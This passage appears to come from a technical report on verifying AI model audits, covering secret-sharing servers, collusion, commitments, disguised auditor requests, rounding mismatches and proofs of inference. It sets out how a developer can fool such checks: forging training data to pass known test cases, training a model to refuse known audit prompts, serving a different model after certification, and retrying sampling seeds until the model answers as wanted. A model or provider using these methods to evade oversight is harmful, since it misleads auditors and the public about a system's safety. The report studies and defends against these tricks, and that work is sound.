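The program recognises the pattern about 99% of the time. The customer accepts a run only if the program is right at every position, so if the program's mistakes were independent, the customer would reject 63% of honest runs with 100-token prompts. Mistakes may well cluster, since every token gets the same pattern, but an auditor would want to know how often honest runs are actually rejected before accusing anyone of cheating.

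Secret sharing also lets the server add something to the activations instead of replacing them, which the 1 in 100 figure does not cover. The program is a single table of weights that turns 2,048 activations into 100 scores, one per pattern, so many changes to the activations leave all 100 scores the same. A server that knew the table could choose such a change to favour "Sorry" and add it to its share at the last position. Tags would catch this, because they detect any change to a shared number.

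#### The comparison with a proof

Pal and colleagues report that their second version, running on Sigma, is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs for language models. For a 100-token answer from Llama2-7B, their version took 2,260 seconds, compared with 35,860 for zkLLM. Checking the answer took 18 seconds, compared with 117 for zkLLM.

The speed advantage over zkLLM is smaller once key delivery is included. Pal and colleagues report 22 seconds for one token, which is close to Sigma's own figure, but that figure leaves out 217 seconds of key delivery. Including it brings the total to about 240 seconds, compared with 370 for zkLLM, so the proof takes only about one and a half times as long. Pal and colleagues also report almost the same speed over a slow long-distance connection. This is hard to reconcile with the 12 gigabytes of messages Sigma exchanges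 in each pass, which would take more than five minutes to send at the stated bandwidth. They also acknowledge that their check, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, is not reliable if all the servers collude.

#### Secret weights

An audit also breaks the assumption that the weights are public. Only the developer could compute the logits for the sentinel tokens, and a developer who gave the servers a safer substitute model could compute those logits from the substitute, so all the sentinel checks would pass.

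Pal and colleagues suggest that whoever prepares the list of logits could use a zero-knowledge proof to show it is correct. For an audit, the proof would have to show that the logits came from the committed weights. At zkLLM's speed of about six minutes per pass, proving 1,000 sequences for a 7-billion-weight model would take about four days. The auditor could then reuse the list for every prompt. But the developer would have to reveal exact logits for all 1,000 sequences, and these would help a competitor train an imitation more than ordinary answers would.

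## Who would run the servers, and what happens if they collude?

The developer and the auditor could each run one of two servers, or both could send their shares to outside organisations running two or three servers. This choice determines who could read the weights or the prompts, who could stop the audit and who could falsify the answers.

### The developer and the auditor as the two servers

In the first arrangement, the developer keeps one share of its weights and sends the other to the auditor, and the auditor keeps one share of each prompt and sends the other to the developer. Collusion then threatens neither side, because the weights and prompts stay secret unless their owner gives away the share it kept. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022), a software library for checking models for discrimination, supports this arrangement and describes it as one in which "each server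 can only trust itself".

Running a server also helps the auditor narrow down who caused a failed run, which it can't do from a failed tag alone. If the auditor ran its server honestly, it knows that the developer or the dealer was at fault, though it might struggle to convince anyone else.

The arrangement protects only secrets that belong to one of the two sides. In *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), a company and a regulator jointly check whether a model treats people differently by race or sex. Each user splits their race or sex data into shares for the company and the regulator, who could expose it by pooling their shares. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the regulator has no incentive to do so. An AI audit that used real users' conversations as prompts would need the same assumption.

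To have this independence, the auditor needs substantial equipment and bandwidth, because its server does about as much work as the developer's. For a model with 7 billion weights, one share takes up 56 gigabytes at 8 bytes per weight, or 224 gigabytes with tags of the size used in VIGOR-DFA. Sigma's servers exchange 12 gigabytes in one pass through such a model, so 1,000 multiple-choice questions would require 12 terabytes of messages. Sending these over a one-gigabit connection takes about 27 hours, even without protection against cheating. The auditor would also have to receive its part of the 563 terabytes of keys estimated earlier. Pentyala and colleagues argue that audits can tolerate long running times, unlike live speech recognition, but a small nonprofit might not have the machines.

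Meta has used a similar arrangement to let advertisers learn how well their campaigns are working. Meta and the advertiser run a joint computation without either showing the other its data. Initially, Meta took months to set this up with each new advertiser, according to *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022).

### Two or three outside hosts

An auditor without suitable machines could use outside hosts. With two hosts, each holds one share of everything, as in most of the examples so far. PrivFair also supports three hosts, provided that at most one is corrupt.

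With three hosts and numbers that wrap around at 100, the secret 37 might be split into 20, 50 and 67, which add up to 137 and wrap around to 37. Host 1 gets 20 and 50, host 2 gets 50 and 67, and host 3 gets 67 and 20. Each host lacks one of the three numbers, so it learns nothing about the secret, but any two hosts can recover it by combining their numbers. If host 3 drops out, the other two can give a replacement the 67 and the 20.

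The table assumes that the servers use tags or similar checks against cheating.

| | Developer and auditor | Two outside hosts | Three outside hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | The auditor, with the dealer's help | Both hosts together, or one host and the dealer | Any two hosts |
| Who can read the prompts? | The developer, with the dealer's help | Both hosts together, or one host and the dealer | Any two hosts |
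| Who can stop the audit? | Either side, or the dealer | Either host, or the dealer | Any host |
| Who can make a wrong answer pass? | The dealer | Both hosts together, or the dealer | Any two hosts |

With three hosts, three different pairs could collude, compared with one pair when there are only two hosts. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of colluding, the total risk would be about 3%. Two hosts with a dealer also form three pairs, any of which could collude to read everything, and a dishonest dealer can corrupt the answers alone. A third organisation is therefore safer as a host than as a dealer. However, three-server systems such as Mosformer are slower because each comparison takes many more rounds of messages.

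### Pooling the shares of a model

Non-colluding servers are mainly used today for private statistics, where collusion does less damage. Suppose two servers add up shares of browser measurements from millions of people. If they pool one day's shares, they can reconstruct that day's measurements, but they would have to collude again to get the next day's.

If two hosts pool their shares of a model, they have the whole model. For a model with 7 billion weights, one host only has to send the other 56 gigabytes, which takes less than a minute at one gigabyte per second. They could also do this years after the audit if both kept their shares, and neither the developer nor the auditor can verify that a host has deleted its share. After a leak, the auditor could write new prompts, but the developer could not make the weights secret again.

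Hosts that pool their shares can still follow the protocol exactly and pass every check, so the audit record would not reveal the leak.

### The dealer knows the masks

A dealer and one server can together break the secrecy of an audit, because the servers see the masked numbers and the dealer knows the masks. In the earlier ReLU example, if a server passed on the masked number 12, the dealer could subtract the mask, 9, and recover the activation, 3. The dealer could recover the weights and prompts in a similar way.

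If the developer and the auditor run the two servers themselves, they still need a dealer to supply the random material, and it must not collude with either of them. Neither can be the dealer, because a party that ran a server and also had the masks could read everything. To avoid trusting an outsider, the two servers have to generate the random material together.

The servers can make Beaver triples with homomorphic encryption, or with oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages without the sender learning which. Xue and colleagues note that newer techniques need much less communication but far more computation. None of these methods produces keys for function secret sharing, which require a separate protocol with at least one round of messages per level of the tree.

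VeriFSS, the dealer-free scheme by Xue and colleagues described earlier, takes two rounds per level, or 32 rounds for a 16-bit input. Each server sends five numbers of about 16 bytes per level, which comes to 1.3 kilobytes per key, more than four times the length of an ordinary key from a dealer. For a billion keys, each server would send 1.3 terabytes, not counting the checks that the keys are valid. The servers can generate many keys in the same rounds, so the volume of data and the computation matter more than the delay.

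Putting the dealer in a protected circuit, as VIGOR-DFA does, avoids most of this traffic, but the circuits can read the numbers they process. If the developer and the auditor ran the servers, the developer would have a chip on its premises that could read the auditor's prompts, and the auditor would have one that could read the weights. Xue and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security guarantee, but each side would have weeks to attempt one unobserved.

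### Who runs such servers today

Several large deployments use Prio, a protocol that Stanford researchers published in 2017. In Prio, two servers add up secret-shared measurements from many phones or browsers.

In 2020, Apple and Google phones began using Prio to report how well COVID-19 exposure notifications worked. One server belonged to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs the free website-certificate service Let's Encrypt, and the other to the US National Institutes of Health. ISRG later reported processing more than 12 billion measurements.

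*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) reports that ISRG's engineers put the two servers on Amazon's and Google's clouds so that neither company could reassemble the data. But a program on one cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to read a file on the other, and a mistake in this setup could have undermined the privacy that the cryptography provided. A full test involved at least three organisations, which did not share a release process "or even calendar server". Debugging was also difficult, because a corrupted share looks like a valid one. Engineers setting up an AI audit would face the same problem with far more shares.

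Firefox uses a successor to this system. In *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, Pitman (2023) explains that Mozilla, which makes the browser, runs one server and combines the totals, while ISRG runs the other. Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists ISRG as an analytics provider. Organisations that subscribe to Divvi Up, ISRG's service, have to arrange the second server themselves, and they may run it. ISRG keeps engineers on call around the clock for its server.

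The protocol behind the Firefox system is still a draft standard. The October 2026 version, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), guarantees privacy if at least one server is honest, but it guarantees correct totals only if both are. Either server can change a total by any amount. Mozilla can accept this because it runs one of the servers and has no reason to falsify its own results. In an audit, the developer has a reason to change the result, so the servers need the more demanding checks described earlier.

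World, which scans people's irises to confirm that each person registers only once, runs a computation closer in scale to a neural network. Its servers compare secret-shared iris data on Nvidia H100 graphics processors, at up to 50 million comparisons per second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators as the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and a centre at UC Berkeley. The two organisations behind World run none of the servers. The security firm Least Authority reviewed the protocol twice in 2024, and its report *World* (2024) records that the second version used three servers instead of two.

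Universities and specialist companies can therefore run secret-shared computations on modern graphics processors, though comparing iris data is much simpler than running a language model. The pool of experienced operators may be small. Nethermind also helps run a network for TACEO, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation*.

An AI audit could divide roles as Firefox does. The developer would run one server, as Mozilla does, and the auditor would hire an independent host to run the other. The weights would be safe as long as the developer guarded its own share. The auditor would need less equipment, but it would have to trust the host not to help the developer read the prompts or forge the answers.

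### Should an audit rely on separate institutions?

The argument for having separate institutions run the servers is that a hacker would have to break into two organisations with different staff and systems, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice at the other one. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's technology chief, argues in *Built for Privacy* (2023) that ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully, so it would have a strong incentive to refuse even if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat.

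Reputation is a weaker safeguard for a model than for browser statistics. It deters hosts from colluding only if they are likely to be caught, and two hosts could pool their shares without leaving any trace in the audit. A leading model is also worth much more to a thief than a day of those statistics.

Separate organisations may also share a weakness. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both servers store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can combine them. Jain and Savage, of Meta, propose a system for measuring advertising that requires server operators who will neither collude nor "be collectively coerced". A government could order both hosts to hand over their shares, so a developer might insist on hosts in different countries.

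Dauterman and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that non-colluding servers exist. A company can rent servers from two cloud providers, but anyone who steals its password can read both shares. Real independence requires separate administrators, and arranging this was slow and difficult in most of the deployments Dauterman and colleagues examined. Some projects leave the problem to policy. In a Singapore government pilot with three servers, IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, assumed that "a suitable governance structure" would prevent collusion.

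Dauterman and colleagues propose making such systems easier to check by running each server's code in protected hardware, ideally from different manufacturers, that would certify which code it was running. A log that nobody can edit would record every version of the code. For an audit, the published code would have no function for exporting shares, so a host could not copy them without breaking into the hardware. This would help with the one failure that tags cannot detect. A developer who could update the code might still insert a back door, but updates could be blocked until the audit ended.

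Some audits can avoid a second operator. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta had tracked which searches Japanese regulators ran in its public library of advertisements, then repeated those searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. A developer that knows the test questions can cheat just as easily. If an auditor tests a lending model on 200 men and 200 women, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, the developer can hide this by changing two answers.

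Godinot and colleagues therefore have the developer answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor privately retrieves only the answers it wants. If the developer had to answer for 40,000 applicants, it would need to change about 200 answers to narrow the gap by the same amount across the whole set. The more answers the developer changes, the more likely the auditor is to catch it, for example by including applicants whose correct results the auditor already knows. The retrieval uses encryption and a single server, so the weights never leave the developer. However, the developer sees every question, including the real ones, and could train its next model on all of them. The method would suit an auditor who wants to prevent selective cheating, but not one who has to keep its biology prompts secret.

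## Does a verified result describe the model that users get?

Suppose the servers behaved honestly, every tag passed, the shares matched the developer's commitment, and the auditor counted 12 harmful answers to its 1,000 prompts. This establishes the arithmetic claim and the fixed-weights claim, but the deployment claim could still be false. The developer might have built the model to pass this audit, or might serve the public a different model. Even with the same weights, the public version uses different arithmetic and adds instructions and filters that the servers never received.

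### A model built to pass the audit

An insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims, and saves money when the model denies them. An auditor requires the model to decide at least 95% of 1,000 test claims correctly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how the insurer can pass with a model that denies almost everyone, if it sees the test claims before it commits to the model.

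The insurer does this by forging training data. Suppose one test claim comes from a 40-year-old who is owed $2,000. The insurer adds it to the training data with the right answer, "approve", then adds four near-copies labelled "deny". Two change only the age, to 39 and 41, and two change only the amount, to $1,999 and $2,001. The insurer does the same for every test claim. If each claim has ten features instead of two, 1,000 test claims need 20,000 near-copies. The insurer then trains a decision tree in the usual way until it fits all the data. Luck and colleagues prove that such a tree approves a claim only if every feature is within the chosen distance of the same test claim. The tree therefore gets every test claim right and denies nearly all other claims.

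Cryptography does not expose the forgery, because the insurer can still commit to the tree and prove both that it trained the tree correctly on the committed data and that the tree's answers are accurate. Comparing the training data with the test data does not expose it either, because the insurer can add copies of the test claims until the two sets look alike. On standard statistical tests, the forged data resembled the test data more closely than honest training data did.

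Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public datasets, reversing the labels to make the model wrong as often as possible. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. A similar attack on fairness audits produced models with almost no gap between the sexes on the audit data and nearly the largest possible gap on other data. The attacks still worked when the developer had seen only a small part of the audit data.

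There is less evidence that the attack works on neural networks. On employment records, a network scored 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on other data, but the researchers had given it very wide layers to encourage it to memorise. They have no proof that the attack works on networks in general. However, a developer who knew an auditor's 1,000 prompts could train the language model to refuse them, and would hardly need forged neighbours.

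Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying private models. Three are vulnerable to the attack as they stand, and three more become vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, as their designers suggest. Of the three that resist it, one makes the developer commit to a model before seeing the test data, and the other two keep checking answers after the model is in use. The researchers do not dispute the cryptography in these schemes. The proofs are true, but they cover only the test cases, and the auditor wants to know how the model behaves on all other cases.

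#### Commit first, then choose the tests

Luck and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of security. A model that passes must have the certified property across the whole population from which the test cases come, up to a small, stated error. For accuracy, a protocol with three steps achieves this:

1. The developer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh test cases at random.
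3. The developer proves that the committed model's error rate on those cases is at most t + δ, where t is the permitted error rate and δ is a margin for chance.

If the model's true error rate is above t + 2δ, it passes with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. If the permitted error rate is 5%, a model passes if it errs on up to 7% of the test cases, and the auditor can be confident that its true error rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

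In the running example, 12 harmful answers in 1,000 would ordinarily let the auditor say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2%. But that bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so if the auditor's staff wrote the prompts, it covers only the kind of prompts they would write. An attacker who spends a week rewording one question might succeed far more often.

Secret sharing makes the second step easier to repeat. In most proof-based audits, the developer sees the test cases once the auditor uses them, so the auditor needs new ones next time. Luck and colleagues list secure joint computation as one way to keep test cases hidden. An auditor who used a public dataset would lose this advantage, even if the servers completely hid which questions the auditor chose.

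*AudiFair*, by Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), also assumes a dishonest developer, and it prevents either side from manipulating the choice of test data. It combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a way for two parties to agree on a random number that neither controls. In a simple version, the developer commits to 62, the auditor announces 75, and the developer then reveals the 62. They add the numbers, wrapping around at 100, and use the result, 37, as the seed for generating the test data. Neither could steer the result because each chose without knowing the other's number.

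Certification happens entirely before deployment and needs no data from real users. The proof took 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check for a model of 100 small decision trees and 10,000 test cases with ten features. Openly generated test data would not suit an auditor with secret biology prompts. That auditor could instead commit to a pool of 10,000 prompts and let the coin toss pick 1,000, which would also reassure the developer that the auditor had not picked the worst ones after seeing some answers.

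### A different model behind the product

A commitment limits which weights the developer can use in an audit, but not which model it serves to the public. The developer could deploy a different model the next day and the commitment would still be valid, so someone has to check live answers against it.

Companies that host other developers' models sometimes serve something else. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights.

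An auditor can check live answers with the users' help. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) certify a model on the questions it receives in service. Users send the auditor commitments to their questions and the answers they got. The developer must later prove, without revealing the model, that the certified model gave those answers and that the answers meet the fairness standard. This works only if the users and the developer do not collude.

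#### Disguised requests

An auditor can also pose as a user. *IMMACULATE*, by Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
2. With every answer, the server sends a commitment to the logits from which it chose each token.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. As soon as an answer arrives, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.
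4. The developer runs the committed model along the same tokens and proves how far its logits are from those the server used.

The server has to commit before it knows whether a request comes from the auditor, so it cannot prepare better logits for audited requests.

Rounding makes logits vary slightly even on an honest server, so Guo and colleagues look at how the distances are spread over many tokens, which they call the logit distance distribution. One measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the server's probabilities and the committed model's. If the server gave "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, and the committed model gives them 52% and 48%, the distance is 0.08. An answer counts as false if too many of its tokens have a large distance.

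| Claimed model | What the server ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Answers flagged as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | The claimed model, with 16-bit numbers | 0.017% | Under 0.001% (estimated) |
| LLaMA3-70B | The same model, with 8-bit numbers | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The claimed model, with 16-bit numbers | 0.17% | Under 0.001% (estimated) |
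| Qwen3-32B | The same model, with 8-bit numbers | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

Even a weak check is enough if the auditor repeats it. Suppose the server cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the false answers. Each audited request then exposes the server with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the server survives N requests with probability 0.999ᴺ. For a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor needs

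N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

The number of audited requests needed does not depend on how many requests the service handles. If the server swaps in a much smaller model and the check catches 42% of false answers, about 70 audited requests are enough.

The calculation assumes that a server fails the audit if even one answer is flagged. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, an honest server would fail about 3% of 3,000-request audits. Guo and colleagues therefore tolerate up to three flagged answers a day. This lowers the chance of catching the cheating server to about 35% per day, but its chance of escaping detection for a month is only about one in 500,000.

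Recording and committing to logits slowed the service by at most 1%. But the prototype produces proofs in an enclave on a CPU, where each takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer took on GPUs. Auditing 3,000 requests a day therefore takes as long as answering 1.2 to 2.7 million, which is still little for a service that handles a billion requests a day.

#### Cheating for reasons other than money

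Guo and colleagues assume that a developer cheats to save money, which excludes one who spends more to serve a different model. They also assume that a cheating server misbehaves on at least 10% of requests. A safety auditor cannot rely on either assumption. A developer might switch to a more permissive model only for a few customers, or only for chemistry questions. If it switched on one request in 100,000, an auditor with a perfect check would still need about 300,000 random requests for a 95% chance of catching a switch. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test that uses only the returned text, also treats rare substitution as the hard case. The auditor should therefore concentrate its disguised requests on the subjects it worries about, and send them from accounts that resemble those of the customers who might be targeted.

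The server in *IMMACULATE* also picks the random number that determines which token it samples. A developer willing to spend extra computing time could try many random numbers until the committed model gave the answer the developer wanted. If the model had a 5% chance of answering only "Sorry", getting that answer would take about 20 tries on average. Letting the user help choose the random number would prevent this.

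### Why the numbers never match exactly

A small rounding difference can change a word in a model's output and everything after it. An auditor who sends the same prompt to the secret-sharing servers and to the public service will therefore usually get different text, even when both use the same weights.

Deployed models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first instead gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests it is processing together.

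*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the token with the highest logit rather than sampling at random. Some large models also send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, and which ones they use can depend on the other requests in the same batch.

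Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes most of this variation, as long as the hardware stays the same. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted this approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

The secret-sharing systems described earlier use fixed-point numbers instead. The order of additions then does not matter, and with exact rounding two runs give identical results. But those results differ slightly from the floating-point ones. With 12 binary digits after the point, 0.001 becomes 4/4,096, or about 0.00098, while a common 16-bit floating-point format stores it as 0.0009995. For large numbers, fixed point is more precise. It stores 100.3 almost exactly, while the floating-point format rounds it to 100.5.

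As with Llama2-7B earlier, this does little harm on average. Ma and colleagues found that BERT models' scores on standard language tests changed by less than one percentage point, sometimes for the better. But a model's answers can change even when its score doesn't, because it can gain as many right answers as it loses.

Approximating activation functions can cause larger differences. *SecDVA* (2026) reports that Shark, the system that protects against malicious servers, replaces GELU with a quadratic function. On random inputs between −10 and 10, the result was off by 2.37 on average. Tags would not reveal this error, because they are only used to check that the servers evaluated the chosen function correctly. The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree on the approximations as well as the weights.

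*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a proof system that authenticates a fixed-point copy of a model but does not prove that the copy is equivalent to the floating-point original. If the rule for converting the weights is public, the developer can commit to both versions and prove that applying the rule to the original weights produces the fixed-point ones. The two versions' outputs will still differ slightly.

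#### How much difference to accept

Comparing the two versions one token at a time makes more sense, because giving both the same preceding text keeps an early difference from affecting later tokens. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a shared random seed. Many systems sample a token by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the largest total, so with the same seed, the provider and the checker add the same noise.

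| | Noise | Provider's logit and total | Checker's logit and total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 5.20, total 5.50 | 5.12, total 5.42 |
| "Sorry" | 0.50 | 4.90, total 5.40 | 4.95, total 5.45 |

Here the provider picks "Sure" and the checker would have picked "Sorry". Rounding could explain the margin of 0.03, but a margin of 3 would be suspicious. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the margins over 300 tokens distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the model the provider claimed to run almost perfectly.

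They set the limit by measuring honest runs on every kind of hardware the auditor will accept. Accepting more kinds makes the check less sensitive. When they pooled two types of Nvidia chip, a small change in how randomly one Qwen model sampled became hard to detect. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, rather than one limit at the end for all the small permitted errors.

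For a safety audit, the auditor also needs to know how often rounding changes a verdict. The developer and the auditor could measure this by running both versions on prompts that neither party needs to hide. Suppose the verdict changes on 5 prompts in 1,000. A count of 12 harmful answers from the secret-shared version might then correspond to about 7 to 17 from the public version. The difference does not matter if the agreed limit is 50, but if the limit is 15, the auditor cannot yet tell whether the public version passes.

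### The rest of the product

Users could get different behaviour even if the weights match. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and made obvious errors in code. The fault was in the sampling, so an audit of the weights would not have found it.

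Providers also change settings deliberately. *API-TAIL* lists the degree of randomness, penalties for repetition, default system prompts (standing instructions that users don't see) and the software that runs the model. Providers seldom document these choices.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such settings matter for coding agents, models that edit and run programs. They served one Qwen model with 27 billion weights in nine legitimate ways, for example by changing the system prompt or switching off its step-by-step reasoning. Three of these configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three alterations to the weights did. One of those alterations removed the model's tendency to refuse requests.

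A single tolerance therefore doesn't work. When Lu and colleagues widened it until all nine honest configurations passed, the test caught none of the three altered models. When they compared services only with the default configuration, the test wrongly flagged honest ones in 68.6% of audits. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also found that changed settings could make its test reject an unchanged model.

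Lu and colleagues address this by including the permitted configurations in the claim. The provider lists them, and the auditor tests whether any single one explains all the evidence. This reduced false accusations for the Qwen model to 1.4%. For a model with secret weights, however, the auditor's reference is the developer's own service. The method can catch a dishonest reseller, but the reference is wrong if the developer has replaced the audited model.

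A developer could commit to much of this configuration in the same way as to its weights:

| Part of the product | What the developer could commit to | What could still vary |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text, or a template | Details added for each user |
| Sampling | The settings, with a seed chosen jointly with the user | Bugs in the live software |
| Filters | Their rules or weights, and their thresholds | Exemptions for particular customers |
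| Routing between models | The list of models and the rule for choosing one | Choices that depend on how busy the service is |
| Tools, such as web search | The version of the program | Whatever the search returns that day |

System prompts and sampling settings are the easiest to include in a verified evaluation, because they are short and rarely need to change during an audit. Filters are often small enough to evaluate on secret shares. Web search is the hardest to include, because the developer does not control the web. The developer could commit to a record of what each search returned, but only after the search.

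The auditor then has to test the configurations that people use. The audit of the bare model was too pessimistic if the filter blocks 10 of the 12 harmful answers, and it may have been too optimistic if a customer's system prompt tells the model to answer every chemistry question. Three system prompts, two reasoning modes and two sampling settings make 12 configurations. The earlier estimate was two weeks for 1,000 answers from a model with 7 billion weights, so testing all 12 configurations on one pair of machines would take about half a year. An auditor would probably run the full set of prompts on the most widely used configuration and a smaller sample on the others.

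### Correct answers to the wrong question

Another of Luck and colleagues' attacks requires no substitution and no knowledge of the test data. A company that wants to certify that it trained a model with differential privacy can use an existing scheme to prove that it followed the standard training procedure. That procedure adds enough noise to hide any one record. But if the company puts 100 copies of one person's record into the training data, the noise is too small to hide their combined effect. The proof is still valid, but the person has much less privacy than the certificate implies.

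A test can also measure the wrong property. A lender that approves applicants by tossing a coin passes a fairness audit that compares only men's and women's approval rates. In the audit of biology prompts, the auditor must decide which answers count as harmful. If its grading program marks every answer that begins with "Sorry" as safe, it will miss an answer that apologises and then gives the instructions. The servers can prove that the committed model produced that answer, but people still have to judge whether it is dangerous and whether 12 such answers in 1,000 are too many.

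## What do proofs of inference and secure hardware offer instead?

An auditor who doubts that two server operators will stay independent can choose a method that doesn't split the model between them. The developer can run the model itself and attach a proof of inference, which shows that the answer came from the model the developer committed to. Or the developer and the auditor can both send their secrets to an enclave, which the machine's owner cannot look into. Each choice changes who sees the weights and the prompts, whom the two sides have to trust, what the audit costs and how large a model it can cover.

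### How a network becomes a set of equations

A proof of inference treats one run of the model as a long list of equations between whole numbers. The auditor could check them by redoing the arithmetic, but that would require the weights and as much computing power as running the model. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a prover (here, the developer) convince a verifier (the auditor) that a long sum is correct while the verifier does very little work.

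Suppose a layer multiplies the weights (3, 1, 4, 2) by the activations (2, 5, 1, 3), and the developer reports the sum 6 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 21. All arithmetic wraps around at 101. The developer pairs the first number in each list with the third and the second with the fourth, and draws a straight line through each pair:

| | First and third number | Second and fourth number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 and 4, so 3 + X | 1 and 2, so 1 + X |
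| Activations | 2 and 1, so 2 − X | 5 and 3, so 5 − 2X |

1. The developer multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the auditor the polynomial (3 + X)(2 − X) + (1 + X)(5 − 2X) = 11 + 2X − 3X².
2. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 10, add up to 21.
3. The auditor picks a random number, say 4. At X = 4 the lines give the shorter lists (7, 5) and (−2, −3), and the polynomial gives −29. The developer now has to show that 7 × (−2) + 5 × (−3) = −29.
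4. A second round, with the random number 10, shortens the lists to −13 and −12 and leaves a single product, 156.

If the developer had reported 22, it would have had to send a different polynomial in the first step. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two of the 101 possible points, so after the random choice of 4, the developer would almost certainly have had another false sum to defend, and the same reasoning applies to each later round.

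At the end the auditor has only two numbers to check. The developer opens its commitment to the weights at the chosen point to confirm the −13, much as in the earlier polynomial check. The −12 becomes the starting point for the same procedure on the previous layer, and the proof continues backwards to the prompt, which the auditor knows. A sum of a million products takes only 20 rounds. In practice the developer usually derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the auditor doesn't have to take part.

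ReLU, GELU and rounding need a different method, called a lookup argument. A public table lists every permitted pair of input and output, and the developer shows that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose the pairs have code numbers from 1 to 16, and the developer used pair 4 twice and pair 7 once. For a random z, the auditor checks that

1/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 7) = 2/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 7).

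The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the developer reported using that entry. A made-up pair with the code 20 would add 1/(z − 20) to the left side, which no table entry could match.

However, a cheater who used the made-up pair exactly 101 times would add 101/(z − 20), which is zero when numbers wrap around at 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion because small numbers make the prover fast, but a 16,384-token run of a model with 32 billion weights needs about 700 billion lookups, more than enough to repeat a made-up pair two billion times. *Sable* therefore checks the lookups in batches of at most about a billion, which is too few for this cheat.

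### Proofs of complete answers

Each token of an answer depends only on the tokens before it, so once the answer exists, a single pass over the whole text reproduces every step. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove a 512-token transcript from GPT-2 in about three and a half minutes, or 0.40 seconds per token. Verifying the proof takes 0.42 seconds. An earlier system, zkGPT, proved each token separately and would have taken 767 times as long to produce the proof.

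zkAgent also covers models that use tools. A dishonest provider could leave the model alone and invent what a web search returned, so Wang and colleagues add proofs that a website really sent the data or that a program really produced the result. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 100 seconds.

*DeepProve*, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), also proves every token of an answer, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. At those rates, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take 19 hours for GPT-2 and 39 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

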